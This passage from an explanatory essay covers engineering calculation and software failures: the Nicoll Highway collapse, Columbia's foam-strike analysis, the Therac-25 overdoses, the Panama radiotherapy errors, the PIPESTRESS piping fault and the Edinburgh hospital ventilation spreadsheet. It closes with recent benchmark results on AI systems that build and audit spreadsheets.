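The contractor made two back-analyses for this section, and the Committee judged both to be flawed. It thought they had become "curve fitting" to justify carrying on, which turned the method "from a benign tool to a treacherous contrivance". The experts agreed that even on the results of the second back-analysis, work in that area should have stopped. The contractor continued despite those results and the readings.

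The Committee held the joint venture responsible for the collapse. It recommended that the public prosecutor consider charges against Nishimatsu, three of its managers and an engineer at the Land Transport Authority, the public client. It also objected that one person had served as both the Authority's project director and the qualified person supervising the work under the building regulations.

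### The foam strike on Columbia

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers assessed the damage while the crew was still in orbit.

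They had no clear picture of the impact. From film of the launch, analysts at Boeing, a NASA contractor, estimated the size of the foam and put its speed at about 750 feet per second (230 metres per second). To predict the damage they used Crater, a formula for how deep a piece of debris will penetrate the tiles that protect the shuttle's underside from heat:

p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 d ρ^0.27 (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) ρₜ^(1/6)).

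Here p is the depth of the hole. L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris, and V is its speed at right angles to the surface. V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and ρₜ are the tile's strength and density.

Crater is an equation that engineers developed in 1966 for tiny meteoroids and modified between 1979 and 1985 for shuttle tiles. It does not describe how a tile breaks. Engineers compared it with tests that fired small pieces of foam and ice at single tiles. They tested nothing larger than 3 cubic inches, about the size of a large walnut, because nobody believed that larger debris could hit the shuttle. Engineers normally used Crater on launch day to decide whether ice falling off the tank would be dangerous.

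| | Tested or valid range | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (cubic inches) | up to 3 | 1,200 |
| Diameter d (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |

The foam had about 400 times the volume of the largest test piece, or 640 times according to one of the estimates that the analysts entered. Volume is the clearest sign of how unusual this impact was, but it does not appear in the equation. Someone who checked only the equation's variables would have found the density, speed and proportions within limits and the diameter three times too large.

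The formula can be applied to a cylinder of any size, but the tests included cylinders only up to three eighths of an inch across and 3 inches long. For a cylinder 6 inches across and 20 inches long, with everything else equal, the predicted depth increases by a factor of (20/3)^0.45 × (6/0.375)^0.55, or about 11. No experiment supported using those exponents at that size. A large block might crush a tile differently from a pellet, or damage several tiles at once.

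### Why the engineers discounted the result

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick. If so, the heat of re-entry could reach the aluminium wing underneath and burn through it. The engineer who ran the program was Boeing-certified but had used it only twice before, and had doubts about applying it to this piece of foam. Boeing was just finishing moving the work from California to Houston, and nobody consulted the more experienced California team.

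The team assessing the debris gave two reasons for thinking the real damage would be less severe than Crater predicted. In the tests, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the debris made, so engineers considered it a "conservative" tool. The equation also left out the denser, much stronger layer at the bottom of each tile.

The second of these is a sound physical reason to expect a shallower hole than predicted, but the team had no test to show whether that layer would stop a block of this size. The argument from conservatism is weaker. Crater overestimated damage from debris of up to 3 cubic inches, but that is very little evidence of how it would perform for a piece 400 times larger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said that Crater's precision was unknown outside the validated limits.

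Crater's prediction concerned the tiles, but the fatal hole was in the leading edge of the wing, so the accident does not show that Crater was right. The leading edge consists of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard heat-resistant composite. For these panels the team used a similar formula, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 with small cylinders of ice. According to this formula, debris striking at more than 15 degrees would go through a panel. Only one of the 15 possible impacts the team identified was on the leading edge, and its angle was 21 degrees.

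The team also set aside this more relevant warning. Foam is less dense than ice, so they judged that foam could strike at up to 21 degrees without penetrating. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody did another analysis. Comparing densities leaves out how much foam there was. The ice cylinders were 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long, and would have weighed about 34 grams. At the estimated size and density, the foam weighed 0.76 kilograms, more than 20 times as much.

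On 7 July 2003 investigators fired a piece of foam of that weight at a leading-edge panel at 237 metres per second. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that it made a hole about 40 centimetres square. The size of the hole surprised the testers, because an earlier shot had only cracked a panel. Scott Hubbard, a member of the Board, said the test had established the "direct cause" of the loss.

Finite element impact programs available in 2003 could handle a wider range of debris than Crater, which gave answers quickly. NASA and Boeing had not approved these programs because comparing their results with tests would have taken a long time.

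### One result believed, the other explained away

An engineer who uses a model outside its valid range has no good reason to trust its result, whether it is reassuring or alarming. The Columbia team therefore had reason to discount Crater, but they discounted only its prediction of a deep hole. They kept the belief that Crater overestimated damage, which came from the same small tests, and used it to conclude that the wing was probably sound. If they had rejected Crater altogether, they would have had no calculation to support that conclusion.

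In both cases, people accepted a result that let the work continue. At Nicoll Highway, Method A justified a lighter wall, and the back-analyses let the digging continue. At NASA, managers had said before any analysis started that the strike posed no safety issue, and they worried about delays to the next launch. The team analyzing the strike never fully explained its assumptions and uncertainties to them.

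Both groups needed measurements. The group at Nicoll Highway had plenty, and should have given them more weight than the model that failed to predict them. On Columbia, the engineers saw that the damage depended on where the foam had hit and wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but NASA's managers declined to obtain them. The Board counted three separate requests for images and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage.

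After the collapse in Singapore, the authorities temporarily stopped twenty other excavations while engineers reassessed their designs. The building regulator called for a check on "all uses" of Plaxis, according to Create Digital's *The construction failures that caused the Nicoll Highway collapse*, and the Land Transport Authority began to require both drained and undrained analyses. For the clay at Nicoll Highway, the two kinds of strength parameter would have given answers that differed by nearly half, a large enough difference for a reviewer to ask which was right. After the loss of Columbia, NASA wrote a standard for models and simulations. Engineers who apply a surrogate model to a structure unlike those in its training data have the same problem as the team that used Crater on Columbia, often without a published table of the model's limits.

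## Program defects in Therac-25, Panama's radiotherapy planning and reactor piping software

Method A and Crater gave misleading results when people used them in conditions they did not suit. A program can also go wrong in ordinary use, because its code contains a mistake or because it accepts input it cannot handle. Faults in two radiotherapy programs killed patients, one in the 1980s and the other in 2000 and 2001. In 1979 the American nuclear regulator ordered five reactors to shut down because of a fault in a program that calculated stresses in pipes, although no pipe had broken.

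### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled accelerator for treating cancer, and installed eleven in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from public documents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete.

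The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. It made X-rays by firing an electron beam at a metal target, which required a beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did. A turntable moved the target into the beam's path for X-rays, or magnets that spread the beam for electrons. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it hit the patient at nearly full strength.

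AECL's earlier Therac-20 had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of its computer. An interlock stops the beam from starting unless the machine is set up safely. On the Therac-25, AECL left out many of these protections and relied on the machine's own software instead. The Therac-25 was not used to design anything, but this decision is relevant to engineering calculations because an interlock does the same job as an independent check of a building's design. Both catch an error without relying on whatever produced it.

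The Therac-20's software contained one of the same faults, but the machine also had hardware interlocks. At the University of Chicago, students learning to use a Therac-20 kept blowing its fuses. After news of the Therac-25 accidents, a physicist there found that the same sequence of keystrokes was responsible. The interlocks had shut the beam off each time, so nobody had been hurt.

### Fast typing and a counter that returned to zero

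In March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when the prescription called for electrons. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen. All the entries now looked correct. The patient should have received 180 rads (an older unit of radiation dose) but received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second, and died five months later.

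The program ran several tasks at once. When the cursor reached the bottom of the screen, one task treated the data as complete and began setting the magnets that steer the beam, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for changes throughout, but a programming mistake made it stop checking after setting the first magnet. If the operator corrected the entry and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds, this task did not detect the change. Another task read the corrected entry and set the turntable for electrons, while the beam remained set for X-rays.

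The fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly. The Tyler operator had become fast through practice, and the centre had treated more than 500 patients on the machine in two years.

The sixth accident, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. Before a treatment, the operator could turn the turntable to a position with a mirror and a light, to see where the beam would fall. During the set-up, a routine ran repeatedly and added 1 to a counter each time. The program checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter occupied one byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so it returned to 0 on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press the "set" button when the counter was at 0, so the program skipped the check and turned on the beam with the turntable still in the light position. AECL corrected this by setting the counter to a fixed number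 instead of adding to it.

A press at a random moment will coincide with a zero about once in 256 times, and even then nothing happens unless the turntable is also in the wrong place. A test team could easily run the machine for weeks without seeing the fault.

### Messages and probabilities

At Tyler the screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. AECL later said it meant that the dose was either too high or too low. The display also showed a dose of only 6 of the 202 units requested, because the strong beam had overwhelmed the dose monitors. Operators were used to malfunctions, sometimes dozens in a day, and could continue after many of them by pressing "P" for proceed. The operator pressed it, and the patient received a second overdose.

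AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction and told the centre that the machine could not have overdosed the patient. The centre resumed treatment. Less than three weeks later the machine malfunctioned in the same way and overdosed another patient, who died within a month. The centre's physicist and the operator worked at the machine until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will, and found that it depended on how fast the operator typed. AECL's engineer could reproduce it only after the physicist explained this. As a temporary measure, AECL told users to remove the key that moved the cursor up and cover its contact with tape.

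In 1983, before any of the accidents, AECL estimated in a safety analysis that the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode was 4 in a billion, and of it selecting the wrong energy, 1 in 100 billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for these figures. The figures also meant little because AECL left out errors remaining in the software and treated the computer as hardware that might occasionally break at random. A programming error instead produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise.

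The eleven Therac-25 machines gave roughly 165,000 treatments, assuming each gave 30 a day, 250 days a year, for two years. Six of these were overdoses, or about 1 in 27,500. If AECL's estimate of 4 in a billion is read as a chance per treatment, it was too low by a factor of about 9,000.

AECL repeated the mistake after the second accident, in Hamilton, Ontario. Its engineers could not reproduce the accident, but guessed that a faulty switch had misreported the turntable's position. They changed the switches and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a university course page, says that investigators of the early accidents looked only at the hardware. Four more overdoses followed. The final corrections, in 1987, included hardware protection that did not depend on the software.

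Leveson and Turner regard the Therac-25 as unusual because coding errors played a part. They say the error is more often in the requirements, which omit a condition that arises when the software is used. What happened in Panama is closer to this kind of error.

### Shielding blocks in Panama

The National Oncology Institute in Panama City treated pelvic cancers with a cobalt machine. Radioactive cobalt gives a steady beam, so the dose depends on how long the beam is on. The physicists calculated this time with a planning program from the American company Multidata. They also traced the outlines of the metal blocks that shielded healthy tissue. The program accepted up to four blocks, but the doctors sometimes wanted a fifth.

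The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) is the report of experts the agency sent to the institute. From August 2000, the physicists got round the program's limit on the number of blocks by entering several as a single block. They traced the outer edge of the whole group and then the edge of the opening in the middle. The program accepted this outline without a warning. Depending on the direction in which the physicist traced the edges, it calculated either the correct treatment time or about twice that.

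The direction of tracing can matter because many programs calculate a shape's area from the coordinates of its corners, using a formula that gives a positive area if the corners run anticlockwise and a negative one if they run clockwise. Suppose a shield is a square of 16 by 16 centimetres with an opening of 12 by 12. Tracing the two outlines in opposite directions gives the correct area of shielding, 256 − 144 = 112 square centimetres. If both are traced in the same direction, the result is 256 + 144 = 400, which is more than the area of the whole square. Multidata's program may have gone wrong in some other way, but this example shows how a program can treat two drawings that look identical as different shapes.

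### What a manual check would have shown

The experts found that the cobalt machine was properly calibrated. Nobody had tested the new way of entering blocks, either by calculating a treatment time by hand or by measuring the dose in a water tank.

Such a calculation is short. Suppose the doctor prescribes 2 gray a day (200 rads), a quarter of it from each of four directions, and the beam delivers 1 gray a minute at the depth of the tumour. Each direction then needs

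0.5 / 1 = 0.5 minutes.

Blocks around the edge of the beam slightly reduce the radiation scattered towards the middle, so the true time might be a few percent longer, but no arrangement of blocks around an open centre could justify a full minute. The physicists could also have tested the method without any theory by entering the same four blocks separately and then as one outline, which should have given the same time. Many clinics now make a second dose calculation for every patient.

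The staff had other chances to notice the error. They were treating similar patients on the same machine for about half as long. From November 2000 doctors saw patients with unusually prolonged diarrhoea and asked the physicists to check the charts. The physicists did, but assumed the computer's treatment times were correct. They found the error only in March 2001, after more patients had become ill.

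### The patients, the physicists and the vendor

Eight of the 28 overexposed patients had died by the time the IAEA team visited in May 2001. The team concluded that radiation had probably caused five of those deaths, and expected most of the survivors to develop serious complications. *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama*, a 2006 paper, reports that 23 of the 28 had died by September 2005, at least 18 of them from the effects of radiation, mostly damage to the rectum.

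The overdose varied between patients, although the IAEA's short summary gives it as 100 percent. According to the 2006 paper, the institute had used the program to calculate treatment times for 56 patients with partly shielded pelvic fields. Only 11 of them received a dose within 5 percent of the prescription. The 28 overexposed patients received between 10 and 105 percent too much.

Prosecutors in Panama charged three of the institute's physicists. In 2004 a court acquitted one and convicted the other two of involuntary manslaughter, sentencing them to four years in prison and barring them from their profession for seven. The US Food and Drug Administration obtained a consent decree against Multidata in 2003. Under this court order, to which the company agreed, Multidata had to stop making and selling its planning systems until it met the agency's rules. Patients' families also brought civil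 claims against the company.

Multidata maintained that its program had calculated correctly from what the users entered and that checking would have revealed the problem. Checking would have revealed it, but the claim that the program calculated correctly is hard to accept, since it gave two different treatment times for the same blocks and displayed no warning with either. The physicists, however, had invented a method that Multidata had not provided for and used it on patients without testing it. The overdoses required both the program's fault and the physicists' failure to test. A Panamanian criminal court could try only people in Panama, so the prison sentences are a poor measure of how responsibility was divided.

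The IAEA warned users of similar planning systems in other countries before its team had finished its report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) passed a warning on to American clinics in *Information Notice 2001-08* (2001).

### Earthquake loads that cancelled out

The NRC had dealt with a very different software fault 22 years earlier. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had used a program called PIPESTRESS to check whether pipes in several nuclear plants could withstand an earthquake. The program's SHOCK 2 subroutine added up the earthquake forces.

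An earthquake shakes the ground horizontally and vertically. Because pipes have bends, either kind of shaking can push a pipe both sideways and up and down. An engineer therefore calculates the vertical force on a pipe support once for each direction of shaking and has to combine the two results.

The method Stone & Webster used gives the largest value each force reaches, but not when it occurs. For example, if horizontal shaking gave +10 kilonewtons and vertical shaking gave −8, SHOCK 2 added them with their signs and got 2. But each force reverses many times during an earthquake, so a force listed as −8 also comes close to +8, possibly just as the other reaches +10. The support might then have to resist as much as 18 kilonewtons.

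A common compromise is to take the square root of the sum of the squares, because the two peaks are unlikely to coincide exactly:

√(10² + 8²) = 12.8 kilonewtons.

| Peak forces (kilonewtons) | Added with signs | Added without signs | Square root of sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 and −8 | 2 | 18 | 12.8 |
| +10 and +8 | 18 | 18 | 12.8 |
| +10 and −10 | 0 | 20 | 14.1 |

The second row helps explain why the fault could go unnoticed. SHOCK 2 gave a higher force than the accepted method where the signs happened to agree, so its results were unsafe at some supports and conservative at others. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) explains that an engineer may add the forces with their signs only after a much more complex analysis that tracks the forces over time.

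### Five months from a heavy valve to the fault

The discovery began with an unrelated mistake in a manufacturer's drawings, which gave the wrong weight for some valves at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania. Stone & Webster was already reanalysing the pipes there for a planned modification, using a newer program, NUPIPE. NUPIPE gave much higher stresses than PIPESTRESS had in 1974, as the NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* (1979) describes.

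The explanation emerged slowly, according to a chronology that the NRC (1979) sent to a congressman. In October 1978 the plant's owner, Duquesne Light, reported an error in a hand calculation. It withdrew the report in November because a later analysis with the faulty program, PIPESTRESS, had found the same pipes acceptable. When Stone & Webster ran the program again with the correct valve weights, the pipes still passed.

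In December Duquesne Light reported that the two programs combined forces differently, but described the newer method only as more conservative. The two models also differed in their distribution of mass and the stiffness of the supports, which could also have explained the discrepancy. NRC inspectors kept asking questions, and on 1 March 1979 they requested a computer run. Stone & Webster had a policy against handing over such proprietary data, so it agreed to bring a run to a meeting instead. Until then, NRC staff had believed that both programs were sound and that someone had made an input error. At the meeting they learned of the defect in SHOCK 2.

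A month later, in its *Application for Withholding Proprietary Information from Public Disclosure* (1979), Stone & Webster asked the NRC to keep the program listings confidential. The firm had spent scores of man-years and hundreds of thousands of dollars on its programs, and said that competitors would otherwise benefit from the work for almost nothing. Its commercial interest was reasonable, but confidentiality also meant that few people outside the firm could have read the code that added the forces.

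### Why the NRC ordered five reactors to shut

On 13 March the NRC ordered Beaver Valley 1, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia to be in cold shutdown within 48 hours. Surry 2 was already closed for repairs. Denton (1979), the NRC's director of reactor regulation, wrote in the orders for Surry that the error might have compromised the plant's basic defence in depth, the principle that if one safety system fails, another is still available. In a letter to a member of the public, he explained that a single earthquake could both break a cooling pipe and disable the systems meant to cope with the break.

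The NRC did not know which pipes were too weak. The first results from Beaver Valley showed several pipes above the permitted stress, and the other plants had used the same program. In an internal NRC memo, *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions*, Kenneke (1979) counted more than 200 analyses to repeat. Replacing the power from each reactor cost roughly $160,000 to $450,000 a day.

Witnesses for Stone & Webster told Congress that, instead of shutting down completely, the plants could safely run at lower power, set up an earthquake watch or add staff. The NRC's chairman replied that lower power would not reduce the pressure in the pipes, that nobody could forecast an earthquake and that extra operators could do little to protect a pipe. A better objection is that the designs contained large margins, so a pipe above the permitted stress would not necessarily break. Kenneke's memo lists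 many of these margins. NRC seismologists also expected an earthquake strong enough to matter only once in 200 to 400 years at each site, which is a chance of between 1 in 800 and 1 in 1,600 per plant during a three-month shutdown. Whether that risk justified the cost of the shutdown depends on how likely the pipes were to fail, which nobody could any longer determine from the calculations.

When the new results exceeded the limits, the owners preferred to analyze the pipes in more detail rather than strengthen them. This resembles the back-analyses at Nicoll Highway, but here the NRC tested the programs against solved problems and had a national laboratory recalculate sample pipes. Maine Yankee restarted on 24 May after its owner's reanalysis found no need to change the pipes. The orders for the other plants ended or allowed a restart in August, though Surry 2 stayed shut for repairs.

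The NRC also asked every other plant about its methods, in a 1979 bulletin called *Seismic Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping*. Another 20 operating plants had used the same kind of addition somewhere, so it is difficult to call SHOCK 2 a programmer's slip. Denton wrote that the technique was not in accord with generally accepted practice, but NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* concedes that part of the industry had accepted it when the plants were designed. The NRC issued guidance on proper methods in December 1974 but did not go back to check older plants. SHOCK 2 probably did what its authors intended, so it would have passed a test of whether the code matched their equations.

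### How people found the faults

| Fault | In use by | Identified | What led people to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, fast editing | 1984 | April 1986 | A physicist and an operator reproduced the second Tyler accident |
| Therac-25, counter | 1984 | Early 1987 | The sixth accident |
| Panama, blocks entered as one | August 2000 | March 2001 | Injured patients |
| SHOCK 2 | 1974 | March 1979 | A second program gave higher stresses |

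Each fault was in use by the date in the second column, if not earlier. The Therac-20 had the editing fault earlier, and Multidata's program could presumably have produced the wrong treatment times before anyone in Panama tried the new method.

Only the piping fault was found without an injury, because somebody ran the same pipes through another program. Even then it took five months, since everyone involved could think of a more ordinary reason for the difference. Staff at Tyler and in Panama also saw results that should have made them question the software. At Tyler, a patient was burned although the display showed almost no dose, and in Panama, a treatment took twice as long as usual.

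Years of apparently successful use had reassured people. The 500 patients at Tyler might have had 20 sessions each, or 10,000 in all. By a standard statistical rule, 10,000 sessions without an accident show only that the risk per session is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95 percent confidence, and this holds only if later operators type as the earlier ones did. In its answers to Senator Hart, the NRC still listed a sufficient history of use as one way to show that a publicly available structural program was valid.

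A long history of use was even weaker evidence that SHOCK 2 was correct, because an underestimated earthquake force has no visible effect until there is an earthquake. One occurred that spring, while Maine Yankee was still shut down under the NRC's order. Technicians at the plant felt the floor vibrate, according to Time's *A long, arduous cooldown at Three Mile Island*, but the magnitude was only 4.0 and the plant was undamaged.

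## Spreadsheet and transcription errors in design

The radiotherapy planning program used in Panama and the piping program PIPESTRESS came from firms that employed programmers, and a regulator could ask those firms how the code worked. But engineers write many of their own spreadsheets and reuse them for years. In Edinburgh, a wrong number in a design spreadsheet went unnoticed through seven years of reviews and delayed the opening of a children's hospital by 20 months.

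### Why spreadsheets are hard to check

A checker usually has to click on each cell in a spreadsheet to read its formula, and few people do that for hundreds of cells.

Suppose an engineer designs several floor beams in a spreadsheet, with one row for each beam, and copies the formulas down from the first row. Each copy refers to cells one row lower than the formula above it does, unless the engineer has fixed the references. If the safety factor of 1.5 for the weight of people and furniture is in one cell and the factor of 1.35 for the weight of the floor is in the cell below, the second beam's formula may use 1.35 for both. The load from people and furniture on that beam is then 10 percent too low, an error that few readers would notice.

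Typing a number over a formula can cause an error much later. The 5-metre beam described earlier had a bending moment of 33.75 kilonewton-metres. If someone types that figure over the formula, it is correct at first. If the owner then widens the opening to 6 metres, the bending moment rises to 48.6 kilonewton-metres, but the cell still shows 33.75.

Most cells also hold numbers without units. The beam carried 3.6 kilonewtons per square metre of floor, or 10.8 kilonewtons per metre of its length. An engineer who enters 3.6 where the formula needs 10.8 designs the beam for a third of its load, and no warning appears. Spreadsheets also seldom come with a list of the cases people have tried or the changes they have made since.

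Errors also arise when people or programs move information from one document to another. This happened in two of the cases reported to CROSS, the slab with half its reinforcement and the eight-storey building whose drawings lacked several columns.

### The environmental matrix

The Edinburgh spreadsheet listed every room in the planned Royal Hospital for Children and Young People, with the temperature, ventilation and other conditions each room needed. It did very little arithmetic. The engineers called it the environmental matrix.

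Designers describe ventilation in air changes per hour, where one air change supplies a volume of air equal to that of the room. The Scottish guidance, SHTM 03-01, recommends 10 air changes an hour in critical care, where patients are more vulnerable to infection, and 6 in single rooms and general wards. If the fresh air mixes evenly, the share of airborne particles left after t hours at N air changes an hour is exp(−Nt). Clearing 99 percent of them takes 28 minutes at 10 air changes an hour and 69 minutes at 4.

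According to the Scottish Hospitals Inquiry's *Interim Report* (2025), the engineering consultants H&K produced the first version of the matrix in 2010. It had a wrong value for single rooms in critical care, which they corrected that December. In February 2012 they issued a new version with a summary sheet of standard room types, to make the matrix easier to review. A "bedroom" or "multi-bed ward" had 4 air changes an hour, and an "HDU" (high dependency unit) had 10. The engineers assigned each room a type and gave it that type's values. In critical care they labelled every patient room except the isolation rooms as a bedroom or a multi-bed ward, and they never used the HDU label.

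In the rest of the hospital, the figure of 4 air changes an hour was deliberate, because open windows would supply the remaining fresh air, but the windows in critical care were to stay locked. A guidance note at the front of the same spreadsheet still gave 10 for critical care, and a temperature study that H&K wrote two weeks later left those rooms out because they would have about 10. The Inquiry therefore concluded that the 4 was a transcription error. Michael O'Donnell of H&K thought that the summary sheet might have "blinded" him and others to the error.

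### Through tender, contract and review

In March 2012 H&K contributed to a statement that the design complied with the guidance. The health board, NHS Lothian, then gave the matrix to three groups bidding to design and build the hospital, without making clear whether its values were requirements or only information. One bidder, Mosaic, changed the value for some critical care rooms to 10 and marked the change in red. Another, IHSL, accepted the matrix as it was. Both also promised to follow SHTM 03-01, and the board's reviewers accepted both bids as compliant. The reviewers had two or three hours for each question, and one estimated a full check would have taken months. H&K had no part in the tender, so the bidders could not ask its engineers whether the 4 was intentional.

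IHSL won. Architects working for its contractor copied the values from the matrix into data sheets for individual rooms, but they were not responsible for checking them against the guidance. The ventilation designer, TÜV SÜD Wallace Whittle, deleted HDU from the list of room types because no room seemed to use it, and did not tell the health board. The matrix still contained the 4 when the board and IHSL signed a £150 million contract in February 2015.

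That November, Wallace Whittle found the contradiction during a line-by-line check. Stewart McKechnie, who led its design team, believed that the guidance required 10 air changes only in isolation rooms. The firm therefore added the words "for isolation cubicles" to the note at the front and left the other rooms at 4. The firm marked other changes in red, including the insertion of the word "the", but not this one. The Inquiry rejected McKechnie's reading. It found no evidence of deliberate concealment on the project, but concluded that the unmarked change disguised the error.

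In 2017 and 2018 NHS Lothian and IHSL argued about the air pressure in the hospital's four-bed rooms, a few of which were in critical care. The health board's clinical director knew that some of the rooms were in critical care, but not that the guidance had separate values for it. Its commissioning manager knew the guidance, but did not realise that any of the rooms were in critical care, which the matrix identified by the code B1. In February 2019 the two sides signed a settlement that specified 4 air changes an hour for 14 of the rooms, including those in critical care. Nobody on NHS Lothian's side had noticed that this departed from guidance the board wanted to follow.

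### The measurements that found the error

The contract required the builder to show that the ventilation matched the matrix. Such tests could not reveal a mistake in the matrix itself.

Donald Inverarity, the health board's lead infection control doctor, had been asking since August 2018 for an independent report on whether the ventilation met the guidance. The board took over the building in February 2019 without one. On 30 May it hired the testing firm IOM to measure the system against SHTM 03-01, not against the settlement. On 19 June the first results showed fewer than 4 air changes an hour in two of the four-bed bays. Staff rechecked the instruments and the calculations because the figures were so unexpected. On 1 July IOM reported that the system could not deliver 10 air changes an hour. On 4 July, five days before the hospital was due to open, Scotland's health secretary postponed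 the move.

The designers had sized the ducts for 4 air changes an hour. The Inquiry's expert engineer thought the ducts could carry enough air for 6, but not for 10. Contractors had to install new ducts and air handling units and alter the ceilings, wiring and pipes around them. The hospital opened fully on 23 March 2021.

The Inquiry gives the reported cost of the delay as £16.8 million. Before the repairs were finished, healthandcare.scot's *Questions remain as hospital delay bill rises to £28m* put the expected bill for bringing the building up to standard and keeping the old site open at £28 million. Audit Scotland reported that the health board also began paying IHSL £1.35 million a month at the handover. Staff rescheduled about 2,255 appointments, but no patient had been treated in the faulty rooms.

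The BBC's *Spreadsheet error led to Edinburgh hospital opening delay* reports that an earlier audit by the accountants Grant Thornton blamed "collective failure" and could not identify a single event that caused the errors. The Inquiry thought the ventilation problems would probably not have arisen without the transcription error. These views are compatible. The wrong value started the trouble, but it reached the finished building only because so many people passed it on.

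The recommended rate of 10 is open to question. Much of the research behind it dates from the early 1970s, and the old children's hospital provided safe care without mechanical ventilation because staff controlled infection in other ways. But the Inquiry's medical expert considered less than half the recommended rate an unacceptable risk without those other controls. Nobody had assessed that risk for the new critical care rooms, because the rate of 4 had not been chosen knowingly.

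### How often spreadsheets are wrong

Raymond Panko has studied spreadsheet errors for decades. He collected laboratory studies in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) and audits of working spreadsheets in *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008). A separate audit, led by the researcher Powell, appears in *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009).

| Evidence | Sample | What counted | Result |
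|---|---|---|---|
| 14 laboratory studies | 967 people working alone | Cells with errors | 3.9% of cells |
| Seven field audits | 367 spreadsheets | Mostly substantive errors only | 24% of spreadsheets |
| The most recent of those audits | Part of the 367 | Mostly substantive errors only | At least 86% of spreadsheets |
| Powell's field audit | 50 spreadsheets, 270,722 formulas | Formula cells affected by an error | 1.79% of formulas |

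Panko attributes the low figure of 24 percent to older audits whose methods would have missed most errors. The later figures may be too high or too low for spreadsheets in general. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) points out that auditors may have picked spreadsheets they already suspected, or important ones that people had checked with unusual care. Audits also define a wrong spreadsheet differently. The accounting firm KPMG counted one as wrong only if the error would matter to a decision maker, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008). Powell's spreadsheets came from organisations such as a bank, a college and two consulting firms, so the error rate in engineering offices could be different.

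Experience seems to reduce spreadsheet errors less than one might expect. *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008) describes an experiment in which business students who had spent at least 250 hours developing spreadsheets made errors at about the same rate as beginners.

A small error rate per cell adds up. If each cell has a probability e of being wrong, and errors in different cells are independent, the probability of at least one error in n cells is

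P = 1 − (1 − e)^n.

If each formula cell has a 1 percent chance of containing an error, and errors are independent, a spreadsheet with 100 formula cells has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99^100). *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) reports that laboratory studies have found errors in at least 1 percent of formula cells, so this example is not pessimistic. At Panko's average error rate of 3.9 percent, the probability is 98 percent.

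Errors in real spreadsheets are not independent, mainly because people copy formulas. In Powell's audit, each mistake affected about ten cells on average. If the 100 cells consist of ten original formulas, each copied into ten cells, there are only ten chances to make a mistake, and the probability of at least one mistake falls to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 percent. But each mistake then affects ten cells. In Edinburgh, a wrong room type similarly gave a whole group of rooms the wrong ventilation. *Correctness is not enough* allows for copying by applying the calculation only to unique formulas.

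Errors also cluster by person. In a small experiment described in *The Wall and The Ball* (2008), 11 people each built a spreadsheet for a simple task. The average cell error rate was 1.67 percent, but nine people got the right final answer and the other two made nearly all the mistakes. Only seven people submitted a spreadsheet for a second task. Five of those spreadsheets were wrong, and the average error rate was 11.86 percent. The formula is best used as a warning that a long spreadsheet probably contains an error. It cannot show whether the error affects the result, or by how much.

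### AI systems that write and audit spreadsheets

Recent tests of AI systems have mostly used business spreadsheets. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tested eight leading language models on 321 tasks based on real company data. The models had to build spreadsheets, find and repair errors in them, or draw charts. The workbooks had about 12 sheets each, and the average task required changes to 594 cells. The best model completed 35 percent of the tasks correctly, and accuracy on the repair tasks was as low as 12 percent.

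A tool can be very accurate cell by cell and still produce a faulty workbook most of the time, so low scores on these long tasks do not necessarily mean a high error rate per cell. If a task counted as correct only when all 594 cells were right, and errors were independent, a success rate of 35 percent would correspond to an error rate of about 0.18 percent per cell, far below the human rates in the table. This comparison is rough, since a model that misunderstands a task will get many cells wrong together.

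*MBABench* (2026) tested AI agents on financial spreadsheets. Some agents typed fixed numbers into cells that should have contained formulas, and some left out unit labels. The numbers were usually correct, so a reviewer who checked only the results would have missed these errors. If a beam design spreadsheet had a fixed number in the bending moment cell, an engineer who later changed the span would still get the old moment.

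*Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) proposes a test that includes error detection and lists engineering among the fields it covers. A design office would need to know how often an AI auditor misses an error that matters, and how many false alarms it raises for each real error it finds.

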